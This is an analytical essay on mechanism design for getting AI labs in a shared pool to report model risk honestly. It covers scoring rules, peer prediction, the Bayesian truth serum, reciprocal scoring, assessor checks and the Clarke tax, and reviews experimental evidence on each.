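|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the safeguards within a week | Before the decision | Yes |
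| The model takes a severely harmful action in a simulated attack | Before the decision | Yes |
| A reportable incident happens within 90 days | After the release | No |
| The model contributes to a catastrophe | Possibly never | No |

Good forecasts of these events narrow down only part of the risk. In the earlier example, A multiplied three probabilities to get a risk of 0.3%, and outside tests could check only one of them, the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

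A track record also takes a long time to build. Suppose two labs both believe that each event in a series has a 30% chance of happening, but one reports 30% and the other reports 20%. By the Brier score, it takes about 340 events before the honest lab has a 98% chance of being ahead. If three labs each release four models a year and the pool scores ten forecasts per release, that is nearly three years of results. If the labs believe the chance is 3% and one reports 1%, it takes about 1,200 events, or almost ten years.

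A regulator could make a lab bet on its model's test result instead of asking for a forecast. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences that have a fixed fee and limit what a company can charge according to the evidence about its model. For example, suppose a licence costs $4 billion and lets A earn $5 billion if its model passes an outside test, and nothing if it fails. Applying makes sense only if A believes its model has more than an 80% chance of passing, so A's application is evidence that it believes this. The regulator doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe or take A's word.

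This approach has a limit that matters for AI, where a model can be dangerous in several ways. Suppose a company must pass more than 75% of a set of hacking tests and more than 75% of a set of biology tests. One of its models passes 100% and 60%, and another passes 60% and 100%. Neither complies, but a service that picks one of them at random for each request passes 80% of each set on average. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that such a licence can keep out every company that breaks the rules and keep in every company that follows them only if every random mixture of rule-breaking services also breaks the rules. A checklist of separate requirements usually fails this condition.

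### When explaining the payment makes people less honest

A proper scoring rule also has to work on the people who make the forecasts. In Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one and then had to report it, so the researchers knew the correct answer for every student.

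The students could win $8, and their Brier score set their chance of winning. This version, called the binarized scoring rule, should make honest reporting the best strategy even for people who dislike risk. All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances, and some of those had a calculator for working out their overall chance of winning.

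| What the students saw | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that an accurate guess gives the best chance | 21.7% |
| The exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% |
| The exact chances | 41.5% |

Half of the students who didn't see the numbers were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the numbers without a calculator. Another group started without the numbers but saw after each round what chance their report had earned them. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

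Most of the false reports moved towards 50%. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest student wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, and many students apparently preferred the more even bet. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyses the original data and confirms this bias. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the original researchers, concludes that the most popular payment rules discourage honest reports.

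For a pool, this bias would be fairly harmless. A forecaster who believed a risk was 1% and wanted a more even bet might report 11%, which errs on the side of caution. But the students had no stake in which urn the computer had picked. A's staff would face the same weak penalty for small misreports, and they would have billions of dollars as a reason to report a lower number. A pool also couldn't copy the treatment that worked best, because a company that stood to lose a release would insist on seeing the formula.

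### Paying labs for predicting one another

Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, so it doesn't need a known outcome. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for information that nobody can check, such as opinions about products.

Suppose labs A, B and C each study the same model and see signs of either high or low risk. A lab that sees high risk thinks there is a 0.7 chance that another lab sees high risk too, and a lab that sees low risk puts that chance at 0.3. Each lab reports only "high" or "low". The pool turns a report of "high" into a forecast of 0.7 that a randomly chosen peer will report "high", and a report of "low" into a forecast of 0.3. It then pays the lab the Brier score for that forecast.

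| Lab's report | Pay if the peer reports "high" | Pay if the peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| "Low" | 0.51 | 0.91 |

If A sees high risk and its peer is honest, A's expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 for an honest report and 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.63 for a false one. A therefore does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do.

In this example the rule just rewards agreement, but it can also reward honesty from a lab that expects to be in the minority. Suppose warning signs are rare, so that a lab that sees one thinks its peer has only a 0.3 chance of seeing one too, and a lab that doesn't see one puts its peer's chance at 0.05. If the pool paid for matching reports, a lab that saw a warning sign would keep quiet. Under peer prediction it earns 0.79 by reporting the sign and 0.73 by hiding it, because the pool scores a report of a sign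 as a forecast that the peer has only a 0.3 chance of reporting one too.

Peer prediction is also far cheaper than scoring a 3% estimate against a catastrophe. A's reward for honesty is 0.79 − 0.63 = 0.16, so if its report decides whether it gets a release worth $5 billion, the weight must be about $31 billion. However, Lehmann points out that these schemes assume people care only about the payment. People who also care about the decision need a different scheme, such as payments tied to the joint decision.

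B also cares about the decision, and if it exaggerates, the other labs have a reason to exaggerate too. Suppose B always reports "high" to delay A's release, C is honest, and A is equally likely to have either as its peer. If A sees low risk, it now expects its peer to report "high" 65% of the time, so it expects to earn 0.77 by falsely reporting "high" and 0.65 by honestly reporting "low".

The worst problem is that the labs can earn more by all giving the same report than by reporting honestly. If all three always report "low", their reports contain no information about risk, yet each lab earns 0.91 every time, while honest labs average 0.79. No lab gains by deviating on its own, since a lone "high" earns 0.51.

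Kong and colleagues adjusted the rule so that honest reporting scores higher than any other stable pattern of reports. They assume that there are only two possible signals, that the pool knows how strongly one lab's signal predicts another's, and that one signal is more common than the other. If both were equally common, as in the first example, labs that all swapped "high" and "low" would score the same as honest ones.

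These assumptions are hard to satisfy for AI risk. The pool would need the 0.7 and the 0.3 in advance, but has no history of catastrophes from which to estimate them. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, also argue that people usually have richer information than two signals and must reduce it to a yes or no. A lab with a 2% estimate would have to decide whether that counted as "high", and other labs might draw the line elsewhere.

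### What players did in an experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, repeatedly played a simple game with two signals and two possible reports. They could see what each combination of reports would pay.

According to Lehmann, players paid by peer prediction quickly began to coordinate on reports that paid more than the truth and carried no useful information. Another group, paid a flat fee whatever they reported, had nothing to gain by lying and mostly told the truth. Peer prediction therefore made reports less honest than a flat fee did.

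The experiment's design put peer prediction at a disadvantage. Players only had to repeat the signal they had received, so telling the truth took no effort, whereas in a real risk assessment a flat fee might lead people to do too little work. Kong and colleagues add that nobody had encouraged the players to see honesty as the natural way to play. Lehmann suggests that a real scheme could avoid the many repeated rounds that taught the players to coordinate, but rival labs would face one another at every release.

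### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each participant answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Prelec's formula rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted. Unlike the original form of peer prediction, the method doesn't require whoever runs it to know beforehand what participants expect of one another.

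If participants predict that 10% will answer "high" and 20% do, each "high" answer scores the natural logarithm of 20 ÷ 10, or 0.69. "Low" answers are less common than predicted, at 80% instead of 90%, and score −0.12. People who have seen a warning sign usually expect more others to have seen it than people who haven't, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

The Bayesian truth serum needs many respondents. Lehmann explains that checking a prediction that one person in 16 will say yes requires at least 16 answers. With three labs, the share that answers "high" can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or one. Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but they are more complicated, and participants can still earn more by colluding. The original also handles only questions with a fixed set of answers, so it could be used to ask labs whether a model's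 risk is above 1% but not what the risk is.

Most experiments on the truth serum have tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked only what they would donate said 77%, and those who had also read that honesty would pay said 47%.

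Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. But it works because people believe the claim, which is guaranteed to be true only if everyone else is honest and the serum's other assumptions hold. In a study by Barrage and Lee, it affected only women and people who were new to such experiments. Two experiments by Weaver and Prelec come closest to testing the formula itself. They showed participants their scores after each question, and the participants' answers became more accurate as the survey went on.

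### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict other forecasters' predictions. The organiser divides them into separate groups and rewards them for coming close to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to work hard and report honestly, its best guess at the other's forecast is its own best guess at the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the weather, oil prices and the number of COVID-19 cases on a particular day. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy by the Brier score. Another could win it for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. In the third group, they drew the winners at random.

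On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score, and both groups were more accurate than the group without an incentive. Their median errors were −0.52, −0.53 and −0.34 respectively (lower is better). On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, reciprocal scoring was somewhat less accurate than the Brier score. The study was a preprint without peer review.

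Lehmann points out that the participants were trying to match an expert panel, not another group like their own. They may have seen the experts as a good substitute for the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be accurate than predicting their peers would have. Karger and colleagues came closer to the full method by asking two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams broadly agreed on which policies would save the most lives, but there was no direct way to check whether they were right.

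*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends adding reciprocal scoring to the ordinary accuracy scores for forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters, where feedback comes too slowly to score people in the usual way. It also proposes using forecasters' predictions of one another's judgements to assess which questions are worth asking and which measures would reduce the risk most. There is some evidence for a closely related method in forecasts of rare events. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

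Karger and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. Forecasters who expect the other group to be biased will copy the bias. They may also be lazy, agree on an answer with a friend in the other group, or ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Lehmann describes a similar scheme in which two players earn points when they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

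For a pool of labs, the most important information would be what A alone knows. Forecasters who are scored on matching another team may leave such information out, and Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has it should use it. If A is trying to match only B and C, the chance that both miss it is 81%, and A would score higher by leaving its own warning sign out of its forecast.

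### Checking a few reports against the truth

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that checking some reports can work better without peer prediction than with it. Its motivating example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can skim an essay and mark it on its length and spelling mistakes, and other students who skimmed it would give the same mark. Peer prediction can't distinguish this agreement from honest agreement about quality. AI labs could likewise agree to call a model dangerous if it took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, without testing it.

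Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a scheme relying only on participants' reports, without information about how their knowledge is related, always has situations where honesty isn't the best-paid outcome. They therefore add a trusted assessor, such as a teaching assistant, who is unbiased but can make mistakes. The assessor checks a random share of the reports and rewards participants for agreeing with the assessment. For the remaining reports, the organiser can either use peer prediction or pay everyone a flat fee. They prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than peer prediction, provided that an uninformative pattern of reports would be stable and better paid than honesty if nobody checked and honest work took no effort. They show that every widely applicable form of peer prediction they know of meets this condition, in some cases under further assumptions about the payments.

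To see why, using the earlier numbers, suppose a trusted assessor sometimes replaces the peer and sees the same kind of signal as the labs. A checked lab that saw high risk then earns 0.79 for honesty and 0.63 for lying. If unchecked reports earn a flat fee, even rare checks make honesty the better choice, because lying pays less when checked and no more otherwise. If unchecked reports earn peer-prediction payments, labs that all report "low" still get 0.91 whenever nobody checks. The assessor would have to check more than 60% of reports before honesty paid better than this arrangement, and more than 71% before a lab that saw high risk would gain by reporting it while the others kept reporting "low".

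Another advantage of the flat fee is that a lab's best choice no longer depends on what it thinks its rivals will report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown say that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

This result is useful for a pool because the assessor doesn't have to know whether a catastrophe would happen. An outside evaluator with full access to A's model could form its own opinion of the risk, and the pool could score A's report against that opinion. The proof assumes that the assessor is unbiased, which is doubtful if A chose the evaluator.

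Checks also don't reduce A's gain from lying. If the assessor checked one report in ten, the weight would have to rise from $31 billion to about $310 billion to outweigh a release worth $5 billion.

### Three to five labs that know one another

Most of this research concerns strangers on the internet or students in large classes. Labs in a pool would know whose reports they had to match, and their staff could talk to one another.

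To stop labs from always reporting "low", the pool could fine every lab when all the reports agree. This works badly in a small group, because honest labs often agree too. Suppose that, in the first peer prediction example, half of all models are dangerous and each lab independently judges the danger correctly 82% of the time, which fits the 0.7 and 0.3. Three honest labs would then all agree 55% of the time, five labs 36%, and 20 labs about 2%.

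The labs could also avoid the fine without being honest. With three labs and a fine of 0.5, labs that took turns reporting "high" while the other two reported "low" would average 0.64 each, compared with about 0.52 for honest labs and 0.41 for labs that always report "low". Their reports would still give no information about the model.

Rivalry makes such deals harder. B loses $2 billion in sales when the pool approves A's model, so it has no reason to join A in reporting "low" unless A does the same for B's model. Suppose both labs' models carry a 2% risk, and B's release is worth as much to B as A's is to A. Counting the expected damage from a catastrophe, B gains 8 − 2 = $6 billion from its own release and loses 2 + 2 = $4 billion from A's, so trading approvals leaves it $2 billion better off. The same few companies would pool assessments for every release, so each could punish a partner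 that broke the deal.

A small pool would also produce too few reports to show which labs were doing careful work. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and real grades from four semesters of a course to test whether peer-prediction payments reflected the quality of each student's grading. The payments mostly did not, and the schemes that measured quality best were also among the easiest to cheat. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some schemes both more accurate and harder to cheat. Students in such courses typically complete around ten assignments, each graded by three to six classmates. Labs that each released four models a year would generate data about as slowly.

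These payments look more promising for people who have no stake in the release. With g at zero, the shading in the earlier formula disappears and even a small weight is enough. The pool could hire several dozen outside forecasters, split them into anonymous teams, show them the labs' test evidence, and score them against each other and against outside test results. Karger and colleagues paid most of their participants $5 each, plus a few $100 prizes. Experts who had to read a lab's records would cost more, but still far less than the $31 billion it would take to outweigh A's interest in its own release. But the forecasters could judge only the evidence the labs showed them.

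## The Clarke tax for a joint release decision

A payment for accurate forecasts has to outweigh the $5 billion that lab A gains from releasing its model. Under the Clarke tax, the pool instead asks each lab what the release is worth to it in dollars, then charges any lab whose answer changes the decision.

The general method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Each lab reports a value for the release, which can be negative, and the release goes ahead if the sum is above zero. The pool then recalculates the sum, leaving out one lab at a time. If leaving a lab out would reverse the decision, that lab pays the net loss its report imposes on the others.

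Suppose A believes the risk is 3%, so the release is worth $5 billion to it after subtracting its expected loss from a catastrophe. The release would also take $2 billion in sales from each of B and C. For simplicity, B and C don't yet count what a catastrophe would cost them.

| Reports | A | B | C | Sum | Decision | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | Release | A pays 4 |
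| B exaggerates | +5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | Block | B pays 3, C pays 1 |
| B and C both exaggerate | +5 | −20 | −20 | −35 | Block | None |

If everyone reports honestly, the release goes ahead only because of A, since B and C's reports add up to −4. A pays 4 and keeps a gain of 1. If B exaggerates its loss as 4, it blocks the release but pays 3, because A and C would together have gained 3. B has paid 3 to avoid a loss of 2. The lie helps C, which pays only 1 to avoid its own loss of 2.

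### Why honesty pays

The other labs' reports set a price, and a lab's own report only determines whether it pays that price. Let v be what the release is really worth to a lab, and S the sum of the other labs' reports. After any charge, the lab is left with

v + S − max(S, 0) if the release goes ahead

−max(S, 0) if it does not

Here max(S, 0) is the larger of S and zero. The lab can't influence that term, so it wants the release exactly when v + S is above zero. The pool applies the same test if the lab reports v, so an honest report always gets the lab the better of the two results. The table shows what A gets when the release's true value to it is 5.

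| Sum of B's and C's reports | A reports 5 (honest) | A reports 20 | A reports 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| +1 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

A might pay 8 for a release worth 5 to it if it exaggerates the release's value, or miss a release that would have cost it 4 if it understates. A doesn't have to guess what B and C will report, whereas under peer prediction its best report depends on theirs.

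But honesty is often only tied for best. In the table, a report of 20 does as well as the truth in two of the three rows. This matters among rivals because one developer can misreport to raise another's charge. If B reports −2.9 instead of −2, the release still goes ahead and B still pays nothing, but A's charge rises from 4 to 4.9. B takes a small risk, because if A's value turned out to be 4.5, B would block the release and pay 2.5 to avoid a loss of 2.

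### Deals between labs

The tax fails if two labs cooperate. When B and C both report −20, they block the release and neither pays, because either report alone would have blocked it. Each avoids a loss of 2. They don't need a contract, since neither can gain by reporting truthfully if the other reports −20. B's only risk is that C reports truthfully, which would leave B with a charge of 3.

A deal in favour of a release is more dangerous. Suppose the release is worth only 3 to A, so the honest reports sum to −1 and the pool should block it. If C reports +20 instead of −2, the sum becomes +21. A pays nothing, because the release would go ahead without A. C pays nothing either, because A's 3 outweighs B's loss of 2, so the release would also go ahead without C. A gains 3 and C loses 2, and A can return the favour by supporting C's next model.

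### Who counts and where the money goes

The sum covers only the labs in the pool. At a 3% risk of catastrophe, the expected loss to everyone outside A is 297, yet the labs' honest reports add up to +1 and the release goes ahead. An official could join the pool and report a value for the public, but that value would be −297 at a 3% risk and −49.5 at 0.5%. The official would therefore need to know the risk, which the pool is meant to estimate. If the official relied on A's estimate, A would have a reason to understate the risk.

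The pool also has to send the charges to someone with no say in the decision, such as the government. If it split A's charge of 4 equally between B and C to cover their losses of 2 each, B could report −2.9 instead of −2 and raise its share from 2 to 2.45. Once the money leaves the group, A is 1 better off than if it had held back its model, and B and C are each 2 worse off. The labs as a group therefore lose 3, even though they made the right decision for the group.

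A would also have a good reason to leave the pool, because its release is worth 5 outside it and 1 inside. A voluntary pool that used the tax would likely lose members just as they had a model ready, so it would probably need a law to keep them in.

The tax also assumes that labs can pay it. Suppose a start-up worth 1 has a model with a 10% chance of earning 80 and a 90% chance of earning nothing, and its release would cost the other labs 20. On average the model earns 8, so the pool should block it. If the start-up exaggerates the model's value to get it released, it owes a tax of 20. If the model then fails, the start-up goes bankrupt and loses only 1. If the model succeeds, the start-up pays the tax and keeps 60. On average the start-up gains 5.1 by lying. The pool could demand the money before the release, but then the labs with the most cash would have the most influence over every decision.

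### When a rival knows more about the risk

So far, each lab has known what the release was worth to it. But A's value depends on the risk, and B may know something about the risk that A doesn't. If B has found a flaw that raises the risk to 10%, the release is worth 8 − 10 = −2 to A, but A doesn't know it. B and C would also lose 100 each in a catastrophe, so each has an expected loss of 12 from the release, including lost sales.

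Suppose A and C believe the risk is 0.5%, while B has evidence that it is 10%, and each lab reports a value based on its own belief. A reports +7.5, C reports −2.5 and B reports −12. The pool blocks the release and charges B 5, the net loss to A and C implied by their reports. But blocking the release helps A and C, because at a risk of 10% A would have lost 2 and C 12. B is willing to pay 5 to avoid losing 12, but a lab with the same evidence and only 3 at stake would let the release go ahead.

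The pool could instead apply B's 10% to all three labs. Then A's value is −2 and C's is −12, so the pool would block the release even without counting B's losses, and B pays nothing. B would also pay nothing if it had invented the 10%, because its report changes the figures that set its charge. It can therefore block any release without paying the tax.

The problem can be fixed if B's only private information is the risk. Counting the lost sales and a loss of 100 for each lab in a catastrophe, the release is worth 4 − 300r to the three labs together, where r is the risk as a fraction. This falls to zero at a risk of 1.33%. At that risk, A and C would together lose 3.33 if the pool blocked the release, so the pool charges B a flat 3.33 for any report above 1.33%. B's own loss from the release is also 3.33 at that risk. If the risk is 0.5%, B would have to pay 3.33 to avoid a loss of 2.5, so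 it doesn't lie. If the risk is 10%, B pays 3.33 to avoid a loss of 12.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that such repairs are possible when each party has a single piece of private information, as long as that information affects the party and the group in a similar way. A lab that profited from danger by selling safety software might not meet this condition, because a higher risk would make the release more attractive to the lab and less attractive to everyone else.

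But B also has private information about its lost sales. Suppose B might be in one of two positions:

| | Lost sales are 3, risk is 0.5% | Lost sales are 1.5, risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to B | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Value to A | +7.5 | +6 |
| Value to C | −2.5 | −4 |
| Sum | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Best decision for the three labs | Release | Block |

The pool should release the model in one case and block it in the other. But B loses 3.5 from a release in both cases, so it will prefer the same report in both, whatever the pool charges.

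Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that this problem is general. When each party has several pieces of private information that also matter to the others, and the parties' information is independent, no system of payments can always produce the decision with the highest total value, except in special cases. One exception is when each party's value depends only on its own information, as the original tax assumes. The working-paper version (Jehiel and Moldovanu 1999) adds that the problem remains even if one party's information has only a tiny effect on another's value. The result holds with no limit on how much money goes in or out, so more money wouldn't solve the problem.

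The problem gets worse when the pool has more than two options, such as a full release, a limited release and no release. The theorem then requires a lab's information to affect the lab and the group in exactly the same proportion across options. Suppose a catastrophe costs A 100 after either kind of release, but costs the three labs together 300 after a full release and 150 after a limited one. One more percentage point of risk then matters equally to A in both cases, but twice as much to the group after a full release. Because the proportions differ, no system of payments will always lead to the best choice. The same problem would remain after almost any change to these numbers.

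The theorem doesn't show how large the losses from the mistakes would be. They are probably small if each lab's information hardly affects the others. In the running example, though, a catastrophe harms everyone else 99 times as much as it harms A, so A's information matters far more to others than to A.

The theorem might not apply to labs because their information isn't independent. They study similar models, so a warning sign at A makes one at B more likely, and the pool could compare their reports, much as peer prediction does. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that this would make some solutions possible, but they call the known schemes of this kind unintuitive and warn that the payments may have no upper limit. A has only 100 to lose.

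McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, report that small changes to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule can restore honest reporting when each party is "informationally small", meaning roughly that its information adds little to what the others know together. A is informationally large when the pool judges A's own model. A would be smaller if B, C and outside evaluators had already tested the model, so shared test evidence could make the tax work better.

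Even a repaired rule may not lead to honest reports. According to *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019), the versions of Vickrey's auction that economists have designed for this problem have many stable patterns of bidding besides the honest one, and many of those produce bad decisions.

### Settling up after the release

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoids the impossibility result by delaying the charges. The parties report their information, the group decides, and each party sees what the decision was actually worth to it before anyone pays or receives money.

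Suppose the pool approves A's release and later charges A whatever the others lost. If there is no catastrophe, B and C each lose 2 in sales and A pays 4. If there is one, they each lose 102 and A pays 204. A's average gain is then

8 − 100r − 4 − 200r = 4 − 300r

After the tax, A's gain from the release equals what the release is worth to the three labs together. A therefore wants the release only if the risk is below 1.33%, and it has no reason to mislead the pool. The pool doesn't need to work out how much of A's value comes from sales and how much from a low estimate of the risk.

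This depends on A being able to pay 204 after a catastrophe in which it has already lost everything. If A knows it will pay only the 4, its average gain is 4 − 100r, so it wants the release at any risk below 4%. At 3% the release is worth 1 to A, so A is again better off if the pool believes the risk is low.

Another difficulty with Mezzetti's rule is that B has to report its loss after the release. The report doesn't affect B's own payment, so B has no reason to lie for its own profit, but it could claim a loss of 20 to hurt A. The pool would need to check B's sales records.

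The pool would also need money. To give B the same incentive as A, it would have to pay B the combined gain of A and C from a safe release, which is 8 − 2 = 6. C would also get 6, while A would pay in only 4. The pool could charge every lab an entry fee to cover the missing 8, but then some labs might prefer not to join. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) describes a similar problem in a simple example of trade between two parties, where Mezzetti's rule led to honest reports and the best decision but never guaranteed that both parties would trade voluntarily.

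### Whether people tell the truth under the tax

Economists have tested the original Clarke tax in the laboratory by asking groups to vote on a project of fixed size. Each participant privately learns what the project is worth to them and then reports a value. Because these values are private, in theory everyone should tell the truth.

Few people reported honestly under the Clarke tax in Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 10% of reports were honest in groups of five or ten people who had read only an explanation of the rule. Attiyeh and colleagues found the failure much more expensive than they had expected and could not explain it. They saw no case for considering the tax further for practical use.

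Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people misreport because they struggle to see that honesty is the only report that is best in every situation, since in any given situation some other report does just as well. When they gave participants detailed tables of the payoffs from each combination of reports, the share of honest reports rose from 16% to 47%. Letting participants experience many values for the project also brought their reports closer to the truth.

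Seeing the exact payments therefore helped here, although it made people less honest under the Brier score. The main problem with the Clarke tax seems to be that people misunderstand it. Labs could hire economists to explain it, but those economists would also notice that two labs can manipulate it by colluding.

Homma and colleagues removed the explanation and kept only the tables. Eighty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played in pairs over 20 rounds, with changing partners. A shared project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other. In 74% of their choices, players of one type picked a number that was best whatever their partner did. Players of the other type did so 82% of the time.

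Each player had two equally good reports, though, and only one was truthful. The player who valued the project at 9 would receive the same pay for reporting 8 or 9. Reporting 8 raised the partner's tax and usually reduced the partner's pay by 10 of 180 points. Players chose 8 in 224 of 400 cases and the honest 9 in only 72. The tables showed both players' pay, so some players may have wanted to narrow the gap with a partner who earned more. B would have a stronger motive than these players to raise A's charge, since A is its competitor.

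Homma and colleagues also compared the tax with voluntary contributions, where the project went ahead only if the two offers covered its cost. The pairs went ahead with the worthwhile project in at least 370 of 400 cases under the tax, compared with 316 under voluntary contributions. But the players earned more with voluntary contributions because the tax took money out of the group. Under the tax, the player who valued the project at 9 earned 150 points when both players used their best strategies, compared with 160 for not taking part.

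Other tests are more favorable to the method. Homma and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Healy in which groups of five chose how much of a public good to buy. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism was the most efficient of the five methods he tried.

The difference may come from what the group is choosing. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many rules that reward honesty also have other stable outcomes, some of them bad, as when B and C both report −20. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) compared the tax with a related rule in which every stable outcome matches the honest one, and participants chose a best strategy significantly more often under that rule. When the decision is yes or no, many false reports do the lab no harm because they don't change the result. If the pool instead chose how long to delay, each false report could leave the lab worse off by moving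 the delay a little away from what it wanted.

Homma and colleagues didn't let the players talk to one another, so their results don't show how often partners would collude.

Groups have rarely used the method to make joint decisions. The economist Nicolaus Tideman tried it with student fraternities in the early 1980s, but there is no well-known case of a government or an industry using it for a decision like A's release. Its most prominent commercial use is in online advertising, where Facebook charges advertisers according to the value their ads displace. Advertisers have a fairly good idea of what a click is worth to them, and they find out within weeks if they were wrong.
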